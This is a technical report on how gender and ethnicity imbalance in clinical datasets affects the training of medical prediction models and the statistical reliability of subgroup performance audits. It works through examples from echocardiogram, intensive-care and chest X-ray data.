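# Gender and ethnicity imbalance in clinical datasets and the reliability of subgroup evaluation

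## What a subgroup evaluation measures

A clinical prediction model takes a patient's data, such as an X-ray or laboratory values, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a disease or suffer a later event. Developers usually report a single performance figure for all the patients they tested the model on. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic, which in this report is sex or gender, race or ethnicity, or a combination of them. In a subgroup audit, the evaluator measures performance separately in each subgroup and compares the results. A difference in performance between subgroups is called a disparity.

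A model's overall performance figure mostly describes the largest group of patients. Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, explain that testing a model that reads heart ultrasounds on a random sample of all patients gives the most weight to the most common kind of patient, so the average can hide poor performance in a small group. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise researchers to look for groups in which a model predicts worse, since using it there could harm patients. They single out sex and ethnic groups, "especially when sample sizes are large enough", a condition that many datasets do not meet.

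One documented harm came from an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that, at the score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted future costs instead of need, and Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick White patients. The study covered 6,079 Black patients, so a small sample did not cause the gap. An audit comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost no disparity.

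### Sex, gender, race and ethnicity in clinical records

Sex covers biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy, as well as sex assigned at birth and the sex on a person's legal documents. Gender is social and includes a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither, and how they present to others. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, a review of online medical calculators, draws the distinction along these lines.

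Hospital software rarely records sex and gender separately. According to *Gender harmony*, a proposal for better standards in health information systems, the vast majority of data fields for sex or gender allow only two values, and many systems have just one field for both. MIMIC-IV, a widely used public database of records from a Boston hospital, has a column named "gender", which MIMIC's *patients table* defines as the patient's "genotypical sex". Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, notes that the article describing the database calls the same column administrative gender, and that the hospital is very unlikely to have tested every patient's genes. An evaluator who reports results "by gender" from this column therefore compares two administrative codes of uncertain origin, and has no way to identify the transgender, nonbinary and intersex patients in the data.

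Race refers to broad social categories such as Asian, Black or White, which people link to ancestry and appearance. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or origin, though US hospital records often note only whether the patient is Hispanic. A Hispanic patient may be of any race, but when Matos, Struja and colleagues (2024) merged three large intensive-care databases in *BOLD*, they could not separate race from ethnicity in any of them. Hospitals and researchers often combine the two deliberately by putting all Hispanic patients into one group and dividing only the rest by race, so a Black Hispanic woman does not count toward the Black subgroup. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* describes this practice and follows it.

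The typical clinical dataset has one binary sex field and at most one combined race or ethnicity field. Some datasets record race and ethnicity separately. *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive* lists 83 collections of cancer images with demographic data, of which 77 gave sex, 54 race and 44 ethnicity. Two public collections of heart tracings, one German and one Chinese, record neither race nor ethnicity, according to *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection*.

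The entries can also be wrong. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared records with the answers of 4,333 parents and found that in one system the recorded race was wrong for as many as one child in five. An audit compares groups as recorded, so a sizeable share of the patients in a small group may not belong there.

### Training, tuning and testing

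To train a model, developers adjust it until its scores agree with diagnoses they already know. Some of the patterns it learns hold only among these patients, by chance, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 trauma patients. They built models to predict death from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise, and varied the number of patients. Models built from small samples appeared to perform much better, on the patients used to build them, than a model built on the full data.

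For this reason developers commonly divide a dataset into three parts, or splits. They fit the model on the training split. On the validation split they tune it, which means choosing between versions and settings. The test split stays out of sight until the end, and only the result on it is a fair estimate of how the model will do with new patients. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup audits, give a typical case. They divided 41,168 chest X-rays into 37,439 for training, 1,972 for validation and 1,757 for testing, with no patient in more than one split. While training, they saved intermediate versions of the model and kept the one that did best on the validation split. (The vocabulary is a trap here. In much of the medical literature "validation" means the final evaluation, and Collins and colleagues complain that researchers use the word inconsistently.)

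Collins and colleagues generally advise against splitting small and moderate datasets into one part for building a model and another for evaluating it, because this leaves too few patients to do either reliably. Small subgroups run short of patients first. If Black patients make up 5% of a dataset, they will make up about 5% of each part after a random split, however few people that is.

### The measures, with a worked example

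Suppose a test set holds 2,000 patients: 1,700 White, 100 Black and 200 from all other groups. In each group, one in ten patients has the disease, a share called the prevalence. Patients with the disease are called positives, and the rest are called negatives.

| Group | Patients | Positives | Negatives | Drop in sensitivity from one more missed positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,700 | 170 | 1,530 | 0.6 points |
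| Black | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 points |
| Others | 200 | 20 | 180 | 5 points |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 0.5 points |

Sensitivity is the share of positives that the model flags. If it flags 136 of the 170 White positives, its sensitivity for White patients is 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. If it flags 153 of the 1,530 White negatives, its FPR for White patients is 10%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the FPR, or 90% here.

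The main difficulty is the small number of positives, shown in the last column of the table. Sensitivity depends only on the positives, and the test set of 2,000 includes 100 Black patients but only ten Black positives. If the model misses one more of them, the group's sensitivity falls by 10 percentage points. The overall figure barely changes even when the model fails severely in this group. If the model caught 80% of positives in every other group but only four of the ten Black positives instead of eight, overall sensitivity would fall from 80% to 78%.

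Sensitivity and FPR both depend on the decision threshold, the score at or above which the model flags a patient. With a lower threshold, the model flags more people, so it detects more of the sick patients but also raises more false alarms among the healthy ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative. The AUROC is still imprecise when there are few positives. The Black patients in the example form 900 pairs of one positive and one negative, but the positives in those pairs are all drawn from the same ten people.

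A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still have different error rates at a shared threshold, if its scores run higher in one group. In the chest X-rays Sutariya and Petersen studied, the AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but specificity at one shared threshold did. An audit that reports only the AUROC would miss this difference, which matters because the threshold determines which patients are flagged.

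Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor choice for comparing groups because it changes with prevalence. A model that flags nobody is 90% accurate in a group with 10% prevalence and 98% accurate in a group with 2%. In a second case study, on skin lesions, Sutariya and Petersen found that accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUROC did not. They attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to how common malignancy was in each subgroup.

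### Observed and true performance

The patients in a test set are a sample, and a different sample would have given different figures. The evaluator uses the sensitivity in the sample (the observed sensitivity) to estimate the sensitivity in the whole patient population (the true sensitivity), which nobody sees directly. The same applies to disparities. An observed gap of 20 points between White and Black patients may reflect a true gap of 20 points, a smaller or larger one, or none.

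The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value, caused by chance in who was sampled. At a true sensitivity of 80%, it is about 3 points for the 170 White positives and about 13 points for the ten Black positives. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would include the true value 95% of the time. The Wilson method, a standard choice, gives a range from 73% to 85% for 136 flagged out of 170, and from 49% to 94% for eight out of ten. Intervals in real audits can be even wider. In the test sets that Feeney and colleagues used, each with four or five scans from Black patients, the 95% interval for the AUROC in this group ran from 0 to 1, the full range of possible values.

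Researchers use a statistical test to check whether an observed disparity is larger than chance would readily produce. The test's power is the probability that it detects a true disparity of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With ten positive cases among Black patients, a test would usually miss even a true 20-point disparity in sensitivity. A result of "no significant difference" in such a test set is therefore very weak evidence that the model works equally well for both groups.

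### The two effects of imbalance

Imbalance in a dataset can harm both the training of a model and its evaluation, and discussions of biased data often conflate the two problems. If the training split has few patients from a group, the model may learn less about how disease looks in that group and so perform worse for it. An evaluator cannot tell whether the model performs worse for a group if the test split contains too few of its patients. Talwar, Turner and colleagues (2025) distinguish these problems in *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research*, a review of 52 papers on rheumatoid arthritis, which is more common in women. Men were the smaller group in all but one of the studies. None of the papers discussed how the imbalance might have affected the model or its evaluation, and only three assessed performance by sex.

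Whether scarce training data harms a group is an empirical question. Talwar and colleagues call the effect complex and dependent on context, and a model may perform well for a group that was rare in its training data. A shortage of test patients, however, makes a group's measured performance imprecise in any context, as a matter of arithmetic, even if the model works equally well for everyone. Suppose a model with a true sensitivity of 80% in every group is run on many test sets like the one above. In about one test set in eight, it will detect six or fewer of the ten Black positives, an observed sensitivity of 60% or less. In about one in nine, it will detect all ten. An evaluator with only one of these test sets might report that the same model is seriously biased against Black patients or that it never misses a positive case among them.

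Training and evaluation also need different remedies. Reweighting the training data, or retraining the model with a better method, does not make an estimate based on ten positives more precise. Only more positives from the group will narrow the interval, and in a fixed dataset those have to come out of the training data. Sutariya and Petersen deliberately made that trade when they built their test set. They drew 35 positives for each diagnostic label from each of the five largest racial groups, or all there were when a group had fewer, and trained on the rest.

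## Counting patients by sex and ethnicity in each split

An audit starts with a table of counts that has a row for every subgroup and, for each split, columns for patients, positives and negatives. The evaluator can fill it in before the model makes any predictions and use it to find subgroups that are too small to evaluate. For example, a subgroup with three positives in the test split will not yield a usable sensitivity, whatever the model predicts.

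*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) includes such a table for race. Its models predict which emergency patients a Boston hospital will admit, so each admission is a positive case.

| Group | Training, admitted | Training, not admitted | Validation, admitted | Validation, not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66,833 | 87,131 | 28,798 | 37,402 |
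| Black | 16,946 | 42,068 | 7,113 | 17,960 |
| Hispanic | 5,487 | 16,486 | 2,360 | 7,059 |
| Other | 5,030 | 11,463 | 2,180 | 5,027 |
| Asian | 3,711 | 8,192 | 1,542 | 3,423 |

The split they call validation is the one on which they report their results. Its smallest cell has more than 1,500 entries, so an audit by race has plenty to work with. (The table has no rows for women and men.)

### Patients, visits and images

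That table counts visits, however, which overstates the share of groups whose members visit more often. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses the same hospital's emergency data and lists both visits and people. Its 32,096 Black patients made 92,168 visits, or 2.9 each, while its 11,211 Asian patients made 18,321, or 1.6 each. Among the four large racial groups, Black patients account for 24% of the visits but only 18% of the people.

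Ten X-rays of one person give an evaluator less information than X-rays of ten people, because a model that gets one of them wrong will probably get the others wrong too. If each patient contributes m images, and the model's errors on two images of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then n images are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, with ten patients, ten images each and a correlation of 0.8, the 100 images are equivalent to 100 / 8.2, or about 12, independent images. An evaluator who treats them as 100 independent cases will think the estimate is almost three times as precise as it is.

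Splitting by image can also cause leakage, where the same patient ends up in both the training and test splits and the model can score well by recognising the person instead of the disease. *FairSSL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training fairer models, reports significant leakage in most earlier work on MODMA, a small collection of brain-wave and speech recordings from people with and without depression. The remedy is to assign each patient to one split and keep all their data there.

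The count table should describe distinct patients, counted before any oversampling, because oversampling inflates the counts of smaller groups. In a second analysis, Licoppe and colleagues balanced the racial groups in the validation split by drawing repeatedly from the smaller ones until each had 66,200 visits. The 66,200 entries for Asian patients came from 4,965 visits, each appearing about 13 times.

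### The smaller of positives and negatives

Evaluators can learn little from a subgroup's total count until they split it by outcome. Even for the AUROC, which uses both positives and negatives, precision depends mainly on the number of whichever is scarcer. The AUROC's variance (the square of its standard error) is roughly the sum of one term that shrinks with more positives and another that shrinks with more negatives. If the two terms carry similar weight, a subgroup with 10 positives and 90 negatives has a variance proportional to 1/10 + 1/90. Doubling the positives lowers this variance by 45%, compared with 5% for doubling the negatives.

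Positives are usually scarce, as in the earlier worked example. In data from a specialist clinic, negatives can be scarce instead, because most people who reach the clinic are ill. This is true of the heart-ultrasound data below.

### Six open echocardiogram datasets

Feeney and colleagues examined the six openly available datasets of echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). EchoNet-Dynamic and Unity do not include race or ethnicity, and CAMUS includes no demographic data. Only EchoNet-LVH already included age, sex and race. Feeney and colleagues retrieved this information from hospital records for TMED-2 and MIMIC-IV-ECHO. The table shows numbers of patients. EchoNet-LVH has four cohorts, one for each combination of heart view (PLAX or A4C) and Californian hospital (Stanford or Cedars-Sinai).

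| Dataset | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | American Indian | Pacific Islander | Other | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMED-2 | 488 | 24 | 17 | 41 | – | – | – | 7 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECHO | 3,012 | 762 | 179 | 115 | 4 | – | 120 | 387 |
| Stanford, PLAX | 5,077 | 476 | 1,328 | 1,733 | 32 | 177 | 936 | 2,242 |
| Stanford, A4C | 3,628 | 313 | 666 | 716 | 13 | 67 | 848 | 1,833 |
| Cedars-Sinai, PLAX | 697 | 239 | 178 | 85 | 4 | 4 | 83 | 19 |
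| Cedars-Sinai, A4C | 1,468 | 353 | 266 | 105 | 4 | 3 | 146 | 6 |

White patients make up at least 42% of every cohort and 85% of TMED-2. No other racial or ethnic group reaches 20% of any cohort, and American Indian and Pacific Islander patients each make up less than 2%. These percentages may understate the problem. Only four of the 4,579 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECHO are American Indian, so most random test splits of the usual size, a fifth of the patients, would contain one of them or none.

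A third of the patients in Stanford's A4C cohort are listed as "Other" or unspecified. An audit by race must either exclude them or treat them as a subgroup that nobody can interpret. An "Other" category can sometimes be resolved from hospital records. TMED-2 had one until Feeney and colleagues went back to the records and found that it consisted mostly of Asian patients and patients with no recorded race.

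Most of the datasets have nearly equal numbers of women and men. The exceptions are TMED-2, with 42% women, and the two Cedars-Sinai cohorts, with 38% and 31%. Sex is missing for 12% of patients in Unity, and the EchoNet-Dynamic documentation does not specify whether the column records sex or gender. None of the six datasets identifies gender-diverse patients, so an audit for this group is not possible.

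These are also totals for whole datasets. To fill in the counts of positives and negatives, an evaluator needs a diagnosis for each patient. Of the six datasets, only TMED-2 has labels for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Feeney and colleagues went on to test two models for this disease.

### TMED-2 and its three test sets

TMED-2 comes from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. Its labelled part has 599 scans of 577 patients, which a specialist graded for stenosis. Its creators published three different random divisions of this part. Each puts about 360 patients in training, 120 in validation and 120 in testing, with no patient in more than one split. The counts below are of scans.

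| Group | All scans | No stenosis | Some stenosis | In the three test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 93 | 412 | 105, 100, 106 |
| Black | 27 | 11 | 16 | 5, 4, 4 |
| Asian | 43 | 15 | 28 | 6, 7, 7 |
| Latino | 17 | 8 | 9 | 4, 8, 3 |
| Women | 254 | 51 | 203 | 53, 54, 46 |
| Men | 338 | 76 | 262 | 67, 65, 74 |

Seven more scans have no recorded race and seven have no recorded sex. All of them are labeled as early stenosis, so leaving them out slightly reduces that label's share of the data.

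Feeney and colleagues ran two models on these test sets. They retrained SAMIL, a model for aortic stenosis, on each of the three training splits. They used PanEcho, a general model from Yale that performs 39 tasks, as published, so the same model was tested on all three test sets. They measured AUROC, which shows how well a model separates patients with any stenosis from those with none, and balanced accuracy on a finer task with three grades, which for SAMIL are none, early and significant. Balanced accuracy is the share of patients the model grades correctly, computed within each grade and then averaged over the grades.

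| Group | SAMIL, balanced accuracy (%) | 95% interval | SAMIL, AUROC | PanEcho, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.8, 70.5, 76.8 | 63 to 84 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.98 | 0.93, 0.81, 0.93 |
| Black | 33.3, 83.3, 66.7 | 0 to 100 | 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Asian | 62.5, 58.3, 44.4 | 33 to 100 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Latino | 100, 100, 66.7 | 33 to 100 | 1.00, 1.00, none | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
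| Women | 89.4, 71.3, 80.9 | 62 to 94 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.99 |
| Men | 60.1, 75.6, 73.8 | 50 to 84 | 0.88, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.87, 0.92 |

Someone who had only the first test set would report that SAMIL is 29 points better for women, while someone who had only the second would report that it is 4 points better for men. The results swing this much even though these are the large subgroups, with about 50 women and 70 men in each test set. The small number of patients without stenosis helps explain why. Going by the share in the whole dataset, about 11 of the 53 women in the first test set should have no stenosis. Those 11 account for a third of the balanced accuracy, so each of them is worth 3 points.

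Some of SAMIL's variation may come from retraining, since each test set was scored by a slightly different model. Retraining cannot explain PanEcho's variation, because the same model was used on all three test sets. PanEcho separated Latino patients perfectly in two of them and ranked every pair of one positive and one negative scan the wrong way round in the third, which has three Latino scans and therefore at most two such pairs. For Black patients, four scans form at most four pairs and five scans at most six, so a single pair changing order moves the AUROC by at least 17 points.

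For Black patients, PanEcho ranked every pair correctly in all three test sets, yet the paper gives an average AUROC of 0.82 and an interval from 0 to 1. Feeney and colleagues obtained both figures by repeatedly drawing patients from each test set with replacement. Redrawing from perfectly ranked patients always gives another perfect ranking, so the average can only have dropped below 1 because some redraws had no positives or no negatives, and the software apparently entered these as zero. Such redraws are common with only four or five scans. The interval is therefore not evidence that PanEcho might rank Black patients backwards, and the test sets contain almost no information about how well it ranks them.

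Feeney and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and conclude that there is insufficient evidence that either model is valid for subgroups by sex, race or ethnicity. Both models did slightly better for women on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they leave open whether more data would remove or enlarge it. Their caution seems right. SAMIL's average balanced accuracy was lower for Black and Asian patients than for White patients, as many readers would expect, but these data are not enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

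### What a random split does to small counts

The three test sets contain 5, 4 and 4 scans of Black patients, which is about what a random draw should give. If a fraction f of all patients is assigned to the test split at random, the split will contain an average of Kf patients from a subgroup of K, with a standard deviation of about √(Kf(1 − f)). TMED-2 has 24 Black patients, so a 20% test split would contain 4.8 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. About one random split in nine would put two or fewer Black patients in the test set, and about one in twelve would put in eight or more.

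The counts are even smaller when divided by outcome. Only 11 of the Black patients' scans show no stenosis. If each came from a different patient, about one in twelve random test sets would include none of them, and neither a false positive rate nor an AUROC could then be calculated for Black patients.

A large subgroup's share of patients varies little between splits. If the subgroup had 2,400 patients instead of 24, the test split would get 480, give or take 20. In the admissions data of Licoppe and colleagues, Asian patients account for 4.5% of training visits and 4.4% of validation visits, and 31% of their visits end in admission in both splits.

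Drift can be larger than chance easily explains. *FairSSL* includes experiments on MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. A caption in its appendix labels the positives "Major Depressive Disorder", but that looks like a leftover from the paper's depression datasets. In the main text, Cheong and colleagues describe the task as predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The shares in each split, after rounding, are these:

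| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 43% | 41% | 52% |
| Women | 57% | 59% | 49% |
| All who died | 21% | 22% | 12% |
| Men who died | 10% | 12% | 6% |
| Women who died | 11% | 10% | 6% |

In the validation split, 29% of the men and 17% of the women died. In the test split, the two rates are almost equal, at about 12%. Anyone who tunes this model for fairness between women and men on the validation split will therefore test it on data where the gap in death rates is almost absent.

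A 9-point drift in the share of men would be unremarkable in a random test split of 100 patients but extraordinary in one of 1,000, where the share would typically differ from 43% by 1.6 points. The usual version of this cohort is large. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) prepared MIMIC-III by the same published recipe and has 4,129 patients in the category "Other race/ethnicity" alone. However, Cheong and colleagues discarded records with more than half of their entries missing, which may have left few patients, or the split may not have been random. The table gives only proportions, so a reader cannot tell what caused the drift, or whether "6%" means six men who died or several hundred. Their chest X-ray data, with 377,110 images, show no such drift.

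### Stratified splitting

The standard remedy for drift is stratified splitting. The developer sorts the patients into strata by subgroup and outcome together, then draws the same fraction at random from each stratum. In TMED-2, the Black patients would form one stratum with stenosis and one without. Taking 20% of each would put about three positives and two negatives into every test set, so no split could lack Black negatives. Stratifying MIMIC-III by sex and death would have given all three splits equal shares of men and of deaths.

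Stratifying keeps subgroup proportions similar across splits but does not add patients, so an estimate based on five Black patients in the test set remains almost as uncertain as before. Stratifying by several variables at once also quickly makes the groups too small to split. Two sexes, five racial groups and two outcomes make 20 cells, and any cell with fewer than five patients is too small to provide one whole patient for a 20% test split.

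This limit affects MODMA even with careful splitting. Cheong and colleagues had 41 people left after removing those who lacked one of the two kinds of recording. They balanced their splits by person and diagnosis, and used five folds, which take turns as the validation split. The share of women still ranges from 24% to 37% across the folds. Each fold has about eight people, so one woman more or less changes the share by 12 points.

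The proportions in the MODMA test set used in *FairSSL* are consistent with a group of 11 people, including two women with depression. If so, sensitivity for women could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One of the paper's measures is women's sensitivity divided by men's, and this ratio is 0.00 for the model with the highest accuracy on MODMA. Cheong and colleagues write that the model's fairness "completely collapses", but missing those two women would be enough to produce this ratio.

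### Small subgroups in the validation split

The validation column of the count table matters as well as the test column, because developers use the validation split to choose settings and thresholds. TMED-2's three validation splits have 3, 5 and 0 scans of Black patients, out of about 120 each. If a developer keeps the model version that scores best overall, three scans in 120 will almost never change the choice. Feeney and colleagues think the small racial subgroups probably had little influence on tuning in their own experiments.

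The same problem affects the decision threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold to catch 90% of positives in a validation split with 100 positives, two of them Black. The scores of the other 98 determine the threshold. If the model gives sick Black patients somewhat lower scores, it will miss more of them, and two patients are too few to reveal this.

A separate threshold for Black patients would be no safer. To catch at least 90% of two positives, the developer has to catch both, so the threshold is the lower of their two scores. The next Black patient with the disease is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest score of the three, and so has a one-in-three chance of scoring below the threshold. The average sensitivity is therefore 67%, short of the 90% target. The developer would need at least nine positives for even the lowest score among them to give 90% on average.

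Hospitals that adopt a model from elsewhere will almost always need this step. PanEcho ranked the White patients in TMED-2 well, with an average AUROC of 0.89, but its balanced accuracy on the three grades was 37%, little better than guessing, because it assigned too little probability to the two grades with stenosis. New thresholds might correct much of this, but the hospital would have to choose them on validation data with few or no Black patients.

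### Who is in a recorded category

All these counts depend on the recorded categories being correct. Hospitals often record race again at each admission, and a patient's entries do not always agree. For MIMIC-IV-ECHO, Feeney and colleagues resolved these conflicts by using each patient's most frequent entry. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* reports that 38% of the 46.8 million people in England with an ethnicity entry from a hospital admission had conflicting entries. The figure was still 19% after the researchers excluded the code for "Not stated".

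Family doctors' records in England are more consistent, though not for every ethnic group. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* covers 19.6 million patients and compares each person's latest entry with the earlier ones. Only 1.1% of patients whose latest entry is White have a conflicting earlier entry, compared with 14.6% of Black patients and 32.2% of patients of mixed ethnicity. The rule an evaluator uses to settle these conflicts will therefore barely change the large White subgroup but may noticeably change the smaller ones.

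Consistent entries can still differ from what patients say about themselves. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary-care records of 5.86 million Americans to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. The two sources differed for 8.0% of people, and the health record listed no race for another 19.3%. Race was missing for 18% of White patients, 35% of Asian patients and 39% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The counts in the paper also imply that, of the roughly 12,700 people listed as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander in the health records, only about 2,300 have a matching entry in the Census data.

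Ouyang and colleagues stress that the Census answers are not a gold standard. One member of a household answers for everyone in it, and people's sense of their own race can change. Among people who answered two similar Census Bureau surveys within a few years, 5.1% were recorded under different categories.

Mixing up groups usually makes a disparity look smaller. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% for White patients and 60% for Black patients, and a fifth of the positives recorded as Black are White, the observed sensitivity for the "Black" subgroup will be around 64%, and the gap will be 16 points instead of 20. Ouyang and colleagues saw a stronger effect on rates of type 2 diabetes. The rate was 1.4 points higher among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among White patients according to the health records, but 5.5 points higher according to the Census categories, which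 also brought in the people whose race was missing.

Many of the errors in recorded race and ethnicity start at the front desk. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, review evidence that clerks sometimes assign a race from a patient's appearance or surname, partly because they find the question awkward to ask. They also cite a study of patients who had stayed in two different hospitals, which found that both hospitals usually recorded the same race for White and Black patients, but that agreement was poor for every other group. Pooling data from several hospitals adds another problem, because their forms use different categories. In one project that Tsalidis and colleagues worked on, some hospitals had more than 100 subcategories of ethnicity, and some offered a "multiracial" box where others let patients tick several races.

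Datasets tend to group patients who fit no other category under "Other". In the MIMIC-III cohort of *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, more than half of the 4,129 patients under "Other race/ethnicity" were of unknown race, and 20.3% of those patients died in hospital. Another 573 had a recorded race that matched none of the standard categories, and 14.0% of them died. Perhaps some patients were too ill to be asked their race. A model's performance for "Other" would then partly reflect how sick patients were on arrival rather than their ethnicity.

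Broad labels can also hide differences even when they are accurate. Movva and colleagues divided the four large racial groups in their emergency data into 26 finer ones, such as Chinese, Korean and Cape Verdean, and tested models that predict admission, early death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. They measured performance on each outcome in four ways, and in 9 of the 12 resulting comparisons, performance varied more among the finer groups within a broad group than among the broad groups. Brazilian patients, whom the database counts as White, had significantly worse predictions than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. Small groups vary more by chance, so Movva and colleagues repeated the comparison after shrinking the broad groups to a similar size, and the result held.

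Finer labels quickly make subgroups small. Movva and colleagues had data on 201,000 people, but their Korean subgroup had only 500. In MIMIC-IV-ECHO, where the same scheme is available, the 115 Asian patients include 66 recorded as Chinese, 10 as Southeast Asian, 8 as Indian and 1 as Korean.

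## What unequal training data does to the model

A table of patient counts by subgroup shows whether a model was trained on few patients from any of them. Whether the model performs worse for those patients as a result depends on how it was trained and how the disease appears in each group.

### Why a small share can harm a group

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the score for a patient lies from the correct answer. Developers usually minimise the average loss over all training patients, so a subgroup counts in proportion to its size. If its share is s, then

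average loss = s × (loss in the subgroup) + (1 − s) × (loss among everyone else)

If a subgroup makes up 5% of the training data, an adjustment that cuts its loss by 0.1 lowers the average loss by 0.005. If the same adjustment raises the loss for everyone else by 0.006, the average loss goes up, and training moves the model in the opposite direction.

Unequal group sizes in the training data matter when a predictor affects risk differently in each group. Suppose each extra unit of a blood marker raises the risk of a disease by 2 percentage points in most patients but by only 1 point in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data. A simple model with one coefficient for everyone will settle near 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 points, if it minimises squared error and the marker is distributed alike in both groups. That is almost right for the majority but almost twice the correct value for the subgroup.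 With equal shares, the coefficient would be near 1.5 points, which is too low for one group and too high for the other.

A neural network can avoid the compromise by learning a separate pattern for each group, provided it can tell the groups apart, which it often can. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which networks accurately identified a patient's sex and age from a chest X-ray. But the network then has to learn the subgroup's pattern from the subgroup's cases alone. If the subgroup has 100 of 2,000 cases, the standard error of the pattern's estimated strength is more than four times as large as it would be if the network could also use the other 1,900.

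Small subgroups also carry little weight when developers use the validation split to choose between versions of a model, as in TMED-2, and the choice can even work against them. For example, if 50 of 1,000 validation patients are from the subgroup, one version might get five more of those 50 right than another version does, but six more of the other 950 wrong. It is 10 percentage points more accurate for the subgroup and 0.6 points less accurate for the rest, and a developer who goes by overall accuracy will discard it.

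### When a small share does no harm

If the marker raises the risk by 2 points in both groups, the coefficient is 2 whatever the proportion of each group in the training data. Patients from either group then provide the same information about the marker's effect, so the coefficient would still be 2 if the subgroup were missing from the data entirely.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) demonstrated both situations by training a network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Changing the share of red and green digits in the training data barely affected accuracy on either colour, because a digit's colour has no bearing on whether it is odd. But when they varied the share of low and high digits, accuracy on each group dropped sharply as its share shrank, because the network had few examples from which to learn whether those digits were odd or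 even.

In their explanation, the network converts each image into a list of numbers, which its last layer uses to make the decision. If sick patients from two groups produce similar lists, and healthy patients do too, the mix of groups in the training data should matter little. Alloula and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups in the probability that a patient's list falls in any given set. It is 0 when the groups' lists have the same distribution and 1 when the distributions don't overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε for both sick and healthy patients, and each image's list stays fixed, then changing the training mix can change a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

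The bound is a very loose guarantee. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, so the bound would permit a change of 34 points. The two colours were about half as far apart, which would still permit a change of about 17 points. The practical support for the idea is the reported correlation between distance and sensitivity to the training mix, which was between 0.60 and 0.95 for two large chest X-ray models.

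### Varying the share of women in chest X-ray data

Most later work starts from an experiment that Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues reported in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They used the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 chest diseases. They set the share of women's images in the training data at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and made sure that women and men contributed equal numbers of images for each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of 48,568 images and measured the AUROC in women and men separately.

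Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the smaller group made up 25% of the training data, its average AUROC was significantly lower than with balanced data. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men did about as well on women as one trained only on women. The same pattern appeared in CheXpert, a second large X-ray dataset, and with two other network architectures.

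The 20 splits reuse the same patients, so their results are not independent and the significance tests overstate the evidence. The agreement across two datasets and three designs is stronger evidence than the tests.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reran the comparison more carefully. They kept one image per patient so that a few people couldn't dominate training (some patients in the NIH data have one X-ray, and one has 184). They chose an image with the disease where there was one, and trained separate models for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women. The proportion of women affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but left much of the gap unexplained. For collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in the NIH data, the AUROC was higher for men at every proportion, even when the model was trained only on women.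 In CheXpert, the AUROC for the same disease was higher for women.

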